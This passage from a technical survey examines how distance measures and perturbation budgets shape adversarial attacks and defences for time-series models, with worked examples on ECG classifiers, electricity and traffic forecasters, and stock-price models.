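| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 52% | 92% |

Training on DTW-AR attacks did not lower accuracy on unaltered recordings, which is encouraging because training on Euclidean attacks did on some datasets. In the last column, however, the trained network did better on attacked recordings than on unaltered ones on four of the five datasets, by 40 points on AtrialFibrillation. A worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, so these inputs were not the worst case for the trained network. The network may have learned to recognise traces of the attack. Measuring how robust each trained network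 is would require running DTW-AR afresh against it.

The comparison with Euclidean defences is also uneven. Belkhouja and colleagues kept the budgets for the two main Euclidean training attacks below 1, then tested the resulting networks with an attack designed to produce large Euclidean distances.

### Does the larger perturbation set favour DTW?

The theoretical case for DTW is the earlier theorem that its perturbation set strictly contains the squared Euclidean one at the same limit δ. At δ = 1, for example, only the DTW set contains the early heartbeat.

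But a strictly larger set at the same δ does not make a distance better, since dividing the Euclidean distance by ten would also produce one.

WISDM, a set of phone-sensor recordings of activities such as walking, gives more direct evidence on whether altered inputs keep their label. Some pairs of recordings from different classes lay within an ℓ2 distance of 2, while standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of recordings. A budget that allowed this success rate could therefore also turn some recordings into ones from another class. Belkhouja and colleagues don't say how many such pairs there were, and a handful of mislabelled recordings could produce the same result. They also don't repeat the measurement under DTW, which brings recordings from different classes closer together as well.

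The paper's appendix offers a partial check on whether DTW puts recordings with the same label closest together. Giving each recording the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW was right 56% of the time on Epilepsy, compared with 95% for a neural network, and 63% on Heartbeat, compared with 70%. So under DTW, many recordings have a nearest neighbour from the wrong class. Euclidean distance might do worse, but the table doesn't include it.

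Warping can also change the label itself. Here is a regular rhythm of three beats, followed by one in which the middle beat comes early:

- regular: (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- irregular: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

DTW stretches and shrinks the gaps without adding to the distance, so these two signals are at distance 0. An irregular rhythm is a main sign of atrial fibrillation, and a defender who trained a heart monitor on this perturbation set would teach it to ignore that sign. Belkhouja and colleagues mention the Doppler effect as a harmless change of frequency that DTW rightly discounts, but a speed radar works by measuring the Doppler shift.

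They ran into a milder version of the problem. Alignments that matched a few samples of one series to very many of the other produced altered recordings that looked nothing like the originals, so they excluded such alignments from the random draw. A common way to exclude them is a warping window, which forbids matches between samples more than w positions apart. At 300 samples a second, a window of 6 lets each beat move by at most 20 milliseconds. The defender can set w, like ε, from the variation between repeat recordings. A narrow window also means that filling the table takes much less computation.

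### Other elastic distances

Researchers call any distance that tolerates misaligned timing "elastic". *Rock the KASBA* (2024), a paper on grouping similar series, describes DTW as the most popular elastic distance but also uses move-split-merge (MSM), which satisfies the triangle inequality. MSM turns one series into another with three operations. A move changes a sample's value and adds the size of the change to the distance. A split repeats a sample and a merge joins two equal neighbours, each adding a fixed amount c.

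With c = 0.1, the early heartbeat is 0.2 away from the original (one merge and one split) and the flat line is 1 away. MSM ranks them in the same order as DTW but, unlike DTW, counts the shift towards the distance. The short and long pulses from the earlier example, which were at distance 0 under DTW, are 0.4 apart under MSM. Because MSM satisfies the triangle inequality, the half-gap rule for setting ε works again.

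The best elastic distance depends a good deal on the data and the task. Comparisons usually draw on *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a collection of 128 datasets, or on its earlier versions. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (2022) used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort series into groups. Averaged over eleven of the datasets, accuracy was 51% for MSM, 48% for Euclidean distance and 46% for DTW. DTW beat Euclidean distance on only two of the eleven. On a dataset of artificial shapes, accuracy ranged from 34% to 72% across ten distances. K-means also averages the series in each group, which may suit some distances better than others.

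DTW looks stronger when the task is to label a series by its nearest neighbour. *The Influence of Global Constraints on Similarity Measures for Time-Series Databases* (2011) counted statistically significant wins and losses between four elastic distances. DTW did best, with 52 wins and 33 losses, but the paper calls the evidence "not overwhelming". In *Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* (2010), DTW was clearly more accurate than Euclidean distance on two classic problems when training sets were small, but the difference disappeared with a few thousand training series.

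That last result doesn't apply to attacks. With thousands of examples, a new series probably has a neighbour with almost the same timing, which Euclidean distance can find. But an attack limit restricts the distance from a single original, and more data doesn't reduce the Euclidean distance between that original and a version with an early heartbeat.

These benchmarks also contain no attacker. A distance can classify ordinary recordings well even if it ignores some strange change, provided that change rarely occurs naturally, but an attacker will look for exactly that change. A distance that penalises every stretch, such as MSM, therefore seems a safer starting point for a defence than plain DTW, even on data where DTW is the better classifier.

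### Limiting the statistics of a series

Another approach compares summaries of the two recordings. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, accept an altered series if each of several statistics stays close to its original value:

$$|S_i(\tilde{x})-S_i(x)|\le\varepsilon_i \quad\text{for every statistic } S_i$$

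The TSA-STAT method uses the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). Recordings with several channels have to meet the limit in every channel.

The early heartbeat has exactly the same statistics as the original, while the flat line changes the mean by 0.2 and the standard deviation by 0.4, so this limit also ranks the two correctly. But none of these statistics depends on the order of the samples, so the irregular rhythm is at distance 0 from the regular one, and an ECG with its samples shuffled at random is at distance 0 from the original. Belkhouja and Doppa began with a longer list that included autocorrelation, which depends on order because it compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. They dropped it, along with other statistics that were hard to keep close to the original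 values during optimisation.

The root mean square is also redundant given the mean and standard deviation, because its square is the sum of their squares. Many benchmark series have been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These series all have the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square, whatever their class, so of the listed statistics, only skewness or kurtosis can distinguish them.

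TSA-STAT's attack replaces the input x with a polynomial in x whose coefficients it adjusts, instead of adding a perturbation. For a single recording, addition can produce any altered input x̃, because x̃ equals x plus the difference x̃ − x. Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that the polynomial reaches altered inputs which addition cannot, but this does not hold for a single recording. The polynomial is useful for a universal attack, where the same coefficients must work on many recordings and the resulting change can vary with each one. In their tests of universal attacks, polynomials did better than a fixed added perturbation, with little gain beyond degree 2.

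The attacks carried over well to networks of a different type on eight of nine datasets. Without access to those networks, they produced the target label on 37% to 89% of inputs for those eight datasets, and on under 6% for the ninth. Training on the altered series raised accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 97% in one case and from 83% to 96% in another. This makes the altered series useful for data augmentation, but it doesn't establish that the limit preserves labels. Belkhouja and Doppa measured the distances between classes under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and found pairs closer together than the size of a typical perturbation. They report no such check for the statistics.

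They also offer a certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of a recording, once with an average of zero and once with a nonzero average in each channel, and counts the labels. If the most common label differs between the two, the method declines to certify. Otherwise it computes a radius δ for the mean from the vote shares p₁ and p₂ of the two leading labels:

$$\delta^2=\max_{\alpha\neq1}\frac{2}{\alpha s}\left(-\ln\Big(1-p_1-p_2+2\big(\tfrac12(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big)\right)$$

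Here s is the sum of the entries of the noise's covariance matrix. On WISDM, about 28% of recordings received a radius of at least 1.

The proof has two faults. One is that it uses the covariance matrix instead of its inverse in the standard formula for how far apart the two noise distributions are. For a single channel with a noise variance of 0.1, this makes the radius ten times too large.

The other fault would remain even if the first were corrected. The argument concerns noise whose average has shifted, which amounts to adding a constant to a whole channel, but Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that the label is safe for every series whose mean lies within δ. If that were true, a network would have to give the same label to any two recordings with the same mean, including recordings of different activities. A corrected proof could at most guarantee that the label is safe against a constant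 offset. Belkhouja and Doppa derive their limits for the other statistics from the limit on the mean, so those limits have the same weakness.

### Wasserstein distance along the time axis

The Wasserstein distance treats a series as a row of piles of earth and measures how much work it takes to turn one row into the other. Moving one unit of earth by one time step costs 1. For a single series the distance has a simple formula based on running totals:

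$$d_W(x,\tilde{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i}x_j-\sum_{j=1}^{i}\tilde{x}_j\Big|$$

A heartbeat that comes one sample early is at distance 1 from the original, and one that comes two samples early is at distance 2. The distance grows with the size of the shift, whereas the DTW distance is zero in both cases. Strictly, the distance is defined only for non-negative series with the same total, and an ECG has negative voltages. The formula still gives a number for such data, but that number no longer measures how much has to be moved and how far.

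A bigger problem is that fast jitter adds very little to this distance. Suppose an ECG has 96 samples. A ripple that adds a and subtracts a in alternate samples has running totals of a, 0, a, 0 and so on, which sum to 48a. For a slow drift that adds a throughout the first half and subtracts it throughout the second, the sum is 2,304a, or 48 times as much. Drift of this kind is a common fault in ECGs, whereas a steady ripple looks odd at once. An attack that minimises this distance will tend to produce ripples.

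Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) based the attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* on the Wasserstein distance. After each step that raises the model's loss, the attack clips every sample to an ℓ∞ limit, then moves the series towards the original until it meets the Wasserstein limit. They found that clipping made the attack more successful and its results harder to see, perhaps because it keeps ripples in the series small. The best success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays.

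On the last two datasets, the success rate sometimes fell with a larger budget. A larger perturbation set contains everything in the smaller one, so the best possible attack cannot get worse, and the decline must come from the optimiser. The comparison with a plain ℓ∞ attack has a similar flaw. The ℓ∞ attack had a budget equal to the largest change in any of the Wasserstein examples, so its perturbation set included all of them. It still succeeded less often in most cases, so it evidently failed to find successful inputs within its budget. The claim that the new attack looks more natural rests on a few plotted examples, not on a test with viewers.

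They also tried a defence, Wasserstein smoothing, which adds random noise to the plan for moving the earth instead of to the signal. The smoothed classifier's label is certain to hold within a radius ζ if its vote share p for that label meets

$$p\ge e^{2\sqrt2\,\zeta/\sigma}(1-p),$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0.01, a radius of 0.01 already requires a vote share of about 94%, and a radius of 0.02 requires 99.7%. In the experiments, full certified accuracy was possible only below a radius of 0.01. With more noise, the defence recovered some correct labels under small attacks but few beyond a distance of 0.06, where the altered ECGs still looked much like the originals.

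### Smooth perturbations and what clinicians notice

People see an ECG as a line, and they notice a small kink in a line much more easily than a slightly darker pixel. Standard attacks on ECG classifiers leave square steps that no heart could produce. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) avoids these steps by passing the perturbation through several blurring filters before adding it to the signal. The widest filter spans 19 samples, about 63 milliseconds. The attack adjusts the perturbation before the filters are applied, so it searches only among smooth changes.

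The smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs it had originally classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered ECGs with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They also tried to pick out the altered ECG in each of 100 pairs, and were right 95% of the time for a standard attack and 62% for the smooth one, where guessing would give 50%.

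Chen and colleagues instead penalise roughness in the perturbation δ = x̃ − x. Their distance is the variance of its steps:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta)=\operatorname{var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1})$$

A ripple of height a scores about 4a². Chen and colleagues point out that a constant offset scores 0. A straight ramp of any slope also scores 0, since all its steps are equal. Chen and colleagues limit this loophole by keeping the altered ECG at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Standard ECG equipment also filters out very slow drift, so it would remove much of a ramp added by an attacker who interferes with the electrodes.

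With either ℓ2 or the smoothness distance, the attack produced its target label at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues showed 57 people recruited online an original ECG with two altered versions, and the smooth version won the vote as the closer match in 81% of comparisons. Three cardiologists then diagnosed a shuffled set of originals and altered versions. They gave every altered ECG, including those made with ℓ2, the same diagnosis as its original, so the diagnosis test was too easy to show a difference between the two distances. Tests in which clinicians try to spot the alteration, like the one by Han and colleagues, are more informative when the attacker has to avoid suspicion.

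Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists were unaffected because the attacks mostly changed the flat stretches between beats, whereas cardiologists diagnose rhythm from the intervals between peaks. Han and colleagues also name these intervals, and the shape of the P wave (the small bump before each beat), as the coarse features that people rely on.

None of the distances so far measures those intervals. The next table applies these distances to the regular rhythm given earlier. Starting the whole recording one sample late is harmless, but moving only the middle beat makes the rhythm irregular, so a good distance should score the first change lower.

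| Distance | Whole recording one sample late | Middle beat one sample early |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 | 6 | 2 |
| DTW | 0 | 0 |
| MSM with c = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TSA-STAT's statistics | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 3 | 1 |
| Smoothness | 2 | 0.67 |
| Total change in the intervals between beats | 0 | 2 |

Only the last row has the correct order. For a rhythm classifier, a defender could therefore limit changes in these intervals to those that occur naturally between recordings with the same diagnosis, and use a smoothness penalty and a cap on voltage for the rest of the signal. Finding the peaks is not a smooth operation, but an attack can check the intervals after each step and undo any step that breaks the limit.

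The attacker may not control timing either. Chen and colleagues also simulated someone who injects interference into a monitor without knowing when the recording starts. They optimised the perturbation over many random shifts and kept it out of the frequencies that ECG equipment removes. It succeeded at least 97% of the time on other patients' ECGs at random shifts, for every pair of original and target labels. They didn't have the equipment to try it on a real device.

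### How the choice of measure affects a comparison

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) attacks recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. It finds a real recording that the network misclassifies, then moves the nearest correctly classified recording of the same class towards it until the predicted label changes. On ECG200, its altered series had an average DTW distance of 0.64 from their originals, compared with 1.17 for projected gradient descent.

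Other measures give quite different ratios. The table shows two, averaged over ten datasets. The first is the size of the change relative to the range of the data. The second is what Wang, Du and colleagues call the camouflage coefficient. It divides the altered series' distance from the average of its original class by its distance from the average of the class the network assigns, after adjusting for how spread out each class is. Lower is better for both.

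| Attack | Relative size of change | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.04% | 0.88 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.86% | 0.89 |
| TSFool | 4.63% | 0.81 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5.16% | 0.94 |
| PGD | 22.71% | 0.99 |

PGD's change is 4.9 times as large as TSFool's by the first measure but only 1.2 times as large by the second. TSFool ranks third on size and first on camouflage, the quantity it is designed to reduce. PGD is also a poor comparison here, because it isn't designed to keep the change small and will readily use its whole budget.

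TSFool also selects which recordings to attack, giving priority to those that already lie near a misclassified neighbour. When Wang, Du and colleagues extended it to every test recording, the average size of its changes rose from 4.63% to 10.71%, which was larger than the average for three of the other four attacks in the table.

In a test of the camouflage coefficient, 65 volunteers judged whether an altered series from TSFool or one from PGD fitted better among originals of its class. TSFool won all seven comparisons, by 396 votes to 45 in total. But all three measures favour TSFool over PGD, so the result cannot show which of them best matches human judgement. Comparing TSFool with Boundary Attack would be more useful, because the size of the change favours one attack and the camouflage coefficient favours the other.

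## Forecasting models: scale, sparsity and overlapping windows

A forecasting model reads recent measurements, such as a town's electricity demand over the past 96 hours, and predicts the next ones. Its output is a series of numbers, so an attacker has no class boundary to push an input across. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fre-CW* that even a small alteration can shift the forecast, and that the harm grows with the error. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) set an error threshold in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, counting an alteration as adversarial only if the forecast error is acceptable without it and unacceptable with it.

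The correct forecast for an altered input is also harder to define. Tampering with a meter doesn't change how much electricity people will use tomorrow, however large the alteration. But the model receives only the altered record, and a useful model has to respond when recorded demand rises. If it is trained to resist alterations as large as the effect of a heatwave, it may learn to ignore heatwaves, which is the forecasting version of an invariance error. A distance that gives little weight to delays, such as DTW, carries a similar risk, because a later peak today may mean a later peak tomorrow.

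Forecasting models also reuse data, because the input window usually moves forward one reading at a time. With a window of 96 hourly readings, each reading appears in 96 successive inputs.

### Tying the budget to the scale of the data

Forecasting data come in different units, such as kilowatts, degrees and numbers of births, so researchers set the budget relative to the scale of each series. Su and colleagues limit each change to a share of the reading. Feng and colleagues apply a limit of 0.25 to normalised series, which is a quarter of a standard deviation if they normalise in the usual way. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply ε by the variance of the input.

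Suppose a household's demand averages 2 kW with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW, and ε is 0.1. The largest change to a reading of 2 kW is then:

| Budget | Data in kilowatts | Same data in watts |
|---|---|---|
| ε × reading | 200 W | 200 W |
| ε × standard deviation | 50 W | 50 W |
| ε × variance | 25 W | 25,000 W |

Variance is measured in squared units, so writing the same data in watts makes the last limit 1,000 times looser. Standardising the data first (shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) removes the problem, because the variance and the standard deviation are then equal.

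Zhang and colleagues describe their attacks as acting on raw inputs and don't mention standardising them. The models they tested rescale their inputs, but only after the attacker has altered them. However, the code probably also standardised the series or rescaled the attack's steps. The white-box attack takes 300 steps of 0.05, so it can move a reading by at most 15. On a dataset of births in the United States, roughly 10,000 a day, it made one model's error about 31 times as large, which a change of 15 could hardly do.

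If ε does count standard deviations, the budgets, which run from 0.25 to 1, are large. A limit of 1 would let each reading change by as much as the series itself typically varies. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations minimal, but their main results average over all these budgets.

For most sensors, a share of the standard deviation is the safest of the three. A share of the reading depends on where the scale puts zero. For example, 10% of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 10% of that is 29 degrees. A share of the reading suits quantities with a true zero, such as demand or prices, and it correctly keeps night-time solar output at zero. The defender should compute the standard deviation from a long clean history, because a limit based on a single quiet window would allow almost no change.

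### Limiting how many readings change

Zhang and colleagues also limit the share r of the L readings in a window that the attacker may alter:

$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_0\le rL \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

With 128 readings, setting r = 25% and ε = 1 allows large changes to 32 readings, while r = 100% and ε = 0.5 allows changes half that size to all 128. Both settings permit an ℓ2 size of up to 5.7, so they are indistinguishable by ℓ2 budget alone. The first might describe an attacker who breaks into a system for a few hours, and the second an attacker who controls the whole feed.

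Searching for the best readings to alter would take too long, so the attack changes the last rL readings, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the most sensitive. This is a plausible choice for an attacker who has only just gained access, but the perturbation set also allows many placements that the attack never tries. A defender who expects scattered tampering should vary the altered positions in training.

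The study covers six foundation models, pretrained on many time series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries small changes to the input and keeps the useful ones. The next table shows how much it increased the forecast error on six of the eight datasets, averaged over 16 combinations of r and ε.

| Data | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
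|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 96% | 39% | 1% | 44% | 15% | 84% |
| Electricity | 145% | 37% | 0% | 6% | 5% | 53% |
| Weather | 219% | 41% | 4% | 13% | 19% | 125% |
| Solar power | 303% | 143% | 6% | 72% | 63% | 164% |
| Sales | 399% | 71% | 23% | 40% | 58% | 217% |
| Births | 316% | 160% | −1% | 39% | 111% | 250% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the white-box attack, damaged TimesFM far more, adding 15 to 49 times the original error. On solar power, where TimesFM's normal error is 36% of actual output, this implies forecasts that miss by about 18 times the output, which even a crude limit on plausible forecasts would catch.

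The other rankings are harder to interpret. PGD raised TimeMoE's error by only 4–81%, but SimBA, which works without gradients, raised it more on all eight datasets. As with BEAT, this suggests that the gradients are hard to follow, not that the model is robust. Zhang and colleagues think the cause is TimeMoE's gating, which routes inputs to different parts of the network. They could not use PGD on Chronos or TabPFN-TS, which convert readings into discrete bins, so they tested those two models only with weaker attacks. UniTS did best against SimBA, but PGD raised its error on sales data by 146%.

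A plausible but wrong forecast may do more harm than an absurd one. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to steer each model towards a modified version of its own forecast, for example one with a slow upward drift. PGD closed 78% to 80% of the gap to a drifting target for TimesFM, and 60% to 64% for Moirai. Shifting only part of the forecast was harder. For TimeMoE and UniTS, the attack moved the forecast farther from the target, so the optimiser had failed.

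They also report that lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings, with r at 50%, increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But because r is a share of the input, the longer input also raised the number of readings the attacker could change from 64 to 256. Su and colleagues, however, found that attacks on a different model grew weaker as inputs lengthened from 48 to 120 readings. Unless a longer window would give a real attacker access to more readings, a defender should cap the number of altered readings, not their share.

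Newer versions of several of these models are already in use, and *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) covers TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-2. High accuracy on clean data does not guarantee robustness. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 models on data with non-adversarial structural faults. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, but TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three largest increases in error on faulty data.

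### One alteration for each reading

Most attacks on forecasting models alter each window separately. The next table shows a possible effect of this with four-hour windows and a limit of 2 on each change.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demand | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| Altered input to the first forecast | 22 | 20 | 26 | 21 | |
| Altered input to the second forecast | | 24 | 22 | 25 | 19 |

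Both inputs stay within the limit, but together they describe an impossible history. Demand in hour 3 is 26 in the first forecast's input and 22 in the second's, although hour 3 was already over when the model made the first forecast. Su and colleagues therefore require every window containing a given timestamp to use the same alteration for it. They call such alterations "temporally unified".

An attacker who intercepts each request to the model could still send contradictory histories, but the defender can catch this by storing the previous window and comparing its overlap with the new one. With that check, the constraint is reasonable for this attacker as well as for one who tampers with a meter or a database.

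The constraint makes attacks much weaker. The table shows how much attacks increase the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road-traffic data when they can change each reading by up to 10%. FGSM is the one-step attack from the panda example, and ADJM is designed for forecasting.

| Attack | Separate alterations | One alteration per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
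| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

Su and colleagues made the older attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting alterations at random for each reading, which wastes much of the optimisation. Their own attack, MI-TGAM, sums each reading's gradients across all the windows that contain it. Its 15.5% is a better estimate of what a consistent attacker can do, though a stronger method might do more.

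Across four models and three datasets, MI-TGAM raised the squared error by an average of 9.5% on traffic, 10.9% on transformer data and 25.7% on electricity use. When the attacker built the alterations on a different model from the target, the averages fell to between 2.1% and 8.0%. Separate alterations lost their advantage in that setting. FGSM's alterations for TimesNet raised TimesNet's error by 85.9%, but raised the error of three other models by an average of 0.2%.

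Su and colleagues also tested SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, on the transformer data with budgets from 5% to 20% of each reading. Under the constraint, larger budgets increased the error for every attack and widened MI-TGAM's lead. At 10%, MI-TGAM raised the error by 10.6% and PGD by 4.7%. They made the comparison with separate alterations only at the 10% budget, so it doesn't show whether the constraint weakens attacks as much at 5% or 20%.

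For a defender, this means measuring d on the whole series and then cutting the altered series into windows. Training on separately altered windows would still cover every consistent attack, but it may reduce accuracy by also defending against impossible histories, in which the same reading has different values in different windows. Each reading is first a value to predict and later part of an input, so the defender also needs to keep the original values as prediction targets and alter only the inputs.

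### Altering selected readings as data arrive

To alter one reading, MI-TGAM uses later readings and the outcomes that the model is meant to predict, which a live attacker wouldn't have. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the attacker see only a buffer of recent data and decide at each step whether to attack. The attacker knows the model, a small convolutional network that predicts household power use one minute ahead.

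INTARG computes an interval that should contain the next reading with a chosen probability. It attacks when this interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones, so it alters fewer than 10% of steps. The researchers compared it with an unselective attack on data scaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for one household with FGSM:

| Limit ε | Error, unselective | Error, INTARG | Detector's F1, unselective | Detector's F1, INTARG |
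|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.253 | 0.369 | 0.165 |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.215 |
| 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 0.172 |

The errors are root-mean-square values. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a lower F1 means the detector did worse. Across all their tests, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.42 times as large as those under the unselective attack.

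That ratio probably overstates the effect of good timing. A wide interval normally means that the model is uncertain, but INTARG treats it as a sign of confidence and so attacks when the forecast would be poor anyway. The paper reports the error only at attacked steps, with no figure for the same steps without an attack. In the table, tripling ε doubled the error for the unselective attack but raised INTARG's by only 17%, as one would expect if much of INTARG's error would have occurred without the attack.

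The idea is still useful for choosing a perturbation set. An attacker with few chances may wait for peaks and sudden rises, and a defence trained on randomly placed alterations would seldom cover those moments. The defender can place alterations there, using only the data available at the time, and write each altered reading back into the buffer so that later windows also contain it.

### Penalising changes in frequency

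Fre-CW adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack to forecasting. It uses the Fourier transform F, which describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a forecaster f and a target forecast y′, it minimises

$$\alpha\big(\|F(\tilde{x})-F(x)\|_1+\|F(f(\tilde{x}))-F(y')\|_1\big)+(1-\alpha)\big(\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2+\text{MSE}(f(\tilde{x}),y')\big)$$

and clips each change to 0.25. The weight α sets how much the frequencies count, and values between 0.5 and 0.7 usually worked best.

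The ℓ1 norm matters here. The ℓ2 size of a change is the same before and after the transform, apart from a constant, so an ℓ2 penalty on frequencies would add nothing new. An ℓ1 penalty favours changes made up of few frequencies. For three changes to 96 hourly readings, all with an ℓ2 size of 1, the plain transform gives:

| Change | ℓ1 size of the frequencies |
|---|---|
| Spike in one reading | 96 |
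| Smooth daily wave | 13.9 |
| Ripple that reverses every hour | 9.8 |

The penalty discourages spikes, which fits Feng and colleagues' observation that their altered series have fewer burrs than those produced without it. But the penalty is smallest for the ripple, the fastest change possible. A defender could instead set a separate limit for each frequency, based on how much that frequency varies between ordinary weeks. These would have to be hard limits, because only the clipping in Fre-CW restricts the perturbation set.

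In tests on two forecasters and six datasets, Fre-CW brought the forecasts closer to their targets than three other attacks did. On ETTh2, one of the transformer datasets, Fre-CW reduced the PatchTST forecaster's average distance to the target from 0.357 to 0.250. The distance was 0.263 without the frequency terms and 0.294 with PGD. But the target was the true future plus 10% of its size, and the unattacked forecast was already 0.336 from the truth. Most of the distance to the target was therefore the model's own error, and an attack could score well by correcting that error. Building targets from the model's forecast, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. When the aim was only to increase the error, PGD beat Fre-CW on one of two datasets.

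### Defences for forecasters

Neither Su and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested a defence, and the INTARG study tested only a detector. Zhang and colleagues report in a December 2025 revision that adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on altered series, made foundation models substantially more robust. It helped even when the training data came from other domains.

Randomised smoothing also works for forecasts, using an average instead of a vote. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input and certifies how far that average can move, since a forecast has no label to preserve. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) had earlier applied smoothing to probabilistic forecasts and found it effective against two kinds of alteration.

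*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) argues that adversarial training is impractical for language models adapted to forecasting because they are expensive to retrain. In *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues leave such models unchanged and screen their inputs instead. Six small networks each check a different kind of evidence, such as the forecast's statistics or its agreement with recent readings, and a seventh accepts or rejects the window. After a rejection, a repair step finds a similar clean window from the same customer and uses it to set how much fine detail to remove.

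The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 for every combination of three energy datasets and two attacks. Repair reduced the squared difference between altered and clean inputs by up to 83%. Detection and repair together took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16 allowed by the standard that Shi and colleagues follow. But neither attack was designed to evade this detector, so the scores don't measure how well it would detect an adaptive attack. A false alarm during a heatwave could also do harm if the repair step smoothed away part of a genuine rise in demand.

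The system accounts for overlapping windows. After rejecting a window, it stores the repaired readings or a fallback in its record of trusted data, so the rejected values aren't used as context for the next decision.

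## Stock prices and order books

The price of one share depends on how many shares the company has issued, so a $1 change means little unless the share price is also known. Suppose an attacker raises one recorded price from $400 to $404. If the company then splits every share into four, the original price becomes $100 in the adjusted history and the alteration becomes $1. The raw ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances both fall to a quarter of their former values, although neither the business nor the attack has changed. Dividing each change by the original price gives 1% before and after the split.

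A fixed dollar budget also treats companies unequally. One dollar is 0.1% of a $1,000 share and half of a $2 share.

### Prices and returns

Traders watch returns, the percentage changes in price from one day to the next, and price alterations of equal size can affect returns very differently. The table shows three alterations to the price of a share that closes at 100 every day. Each has an ℓ2 size of about 2.24 in price.

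| Alteration | Largest daily return | ℓ2 size of the change in returns |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on five days in a row | 1.00% | 1.4% |
| +1 on five days, every other day | 1.00% | 3.1% |
| +2.24 on one day | 2.24% | 3.1% |

Raising the price on five consecutive days produces only two unusual returns, +1% at the start and −0.99% at the end. The single raised day produces +2.24% and then −2.19%. Only the returns distinguish the three alterations, because every original price is 100 and dividing by it leaves the alterations equal in size.

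A limit on returns alone has the opposite weakness. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the return on each of 100 days gives a change in returns with an ℓ2 size of 1%, less than any row of the table, but the last price ends up 10.5% too high. A defender can limit both, much as BEAT does with the position and velocity of joints:

$$d(x,\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(\log\tilde{x}_t-\log x_t)^2+\frac{w}{T}\sum_{t}(\tilde{r}_t-r_t)^2,\qquad r_t=\log x_t-\log x_{t-1}$$

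The weight w sets the balance between price levels and returns. A stock split doesn't change this distance, and an attack that works on the logarithms cannot produce a negative price. The studies below don't use this combination, so it is an untested suggestion.

### A price-relative norm in a trading attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) divide each change δᵢ by the price xᵢ:

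$$\|\delta\|_x=\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\Big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

A budget of 0.016 lets the attacker change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each or a hundred by 0.16% each. The attack must also keep every price positive. Any budget below 1 already guarantees this, since no price can fall by 100%, so the constraint matters only for larger budgets or during the search.

The model under attack takes 241 daily prices of a large American company in the S&P 500 index and gives a probability distribution for the next ten. It estimates averages by drawing many random futures, which makes the gradient hard to compute. One version of the attack writes each random future as a formula in the input prices and independent noise, then differentiates the formula. With the distance between original and altered prices limited to 0.1, this version succeeded in 16% more cases than one that used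 an older way of estimating the gradient.

In the trading experiment, a strategy bought the ten shares with the highest predicted ten-day return and sold short the ten with the lowest (it borrowed and sold them, which makes money if their prices fall). Without an attack it gained about 0.96% over the ten days. The attacker altered the price histories to reverse the model's ranking, and a budget of 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

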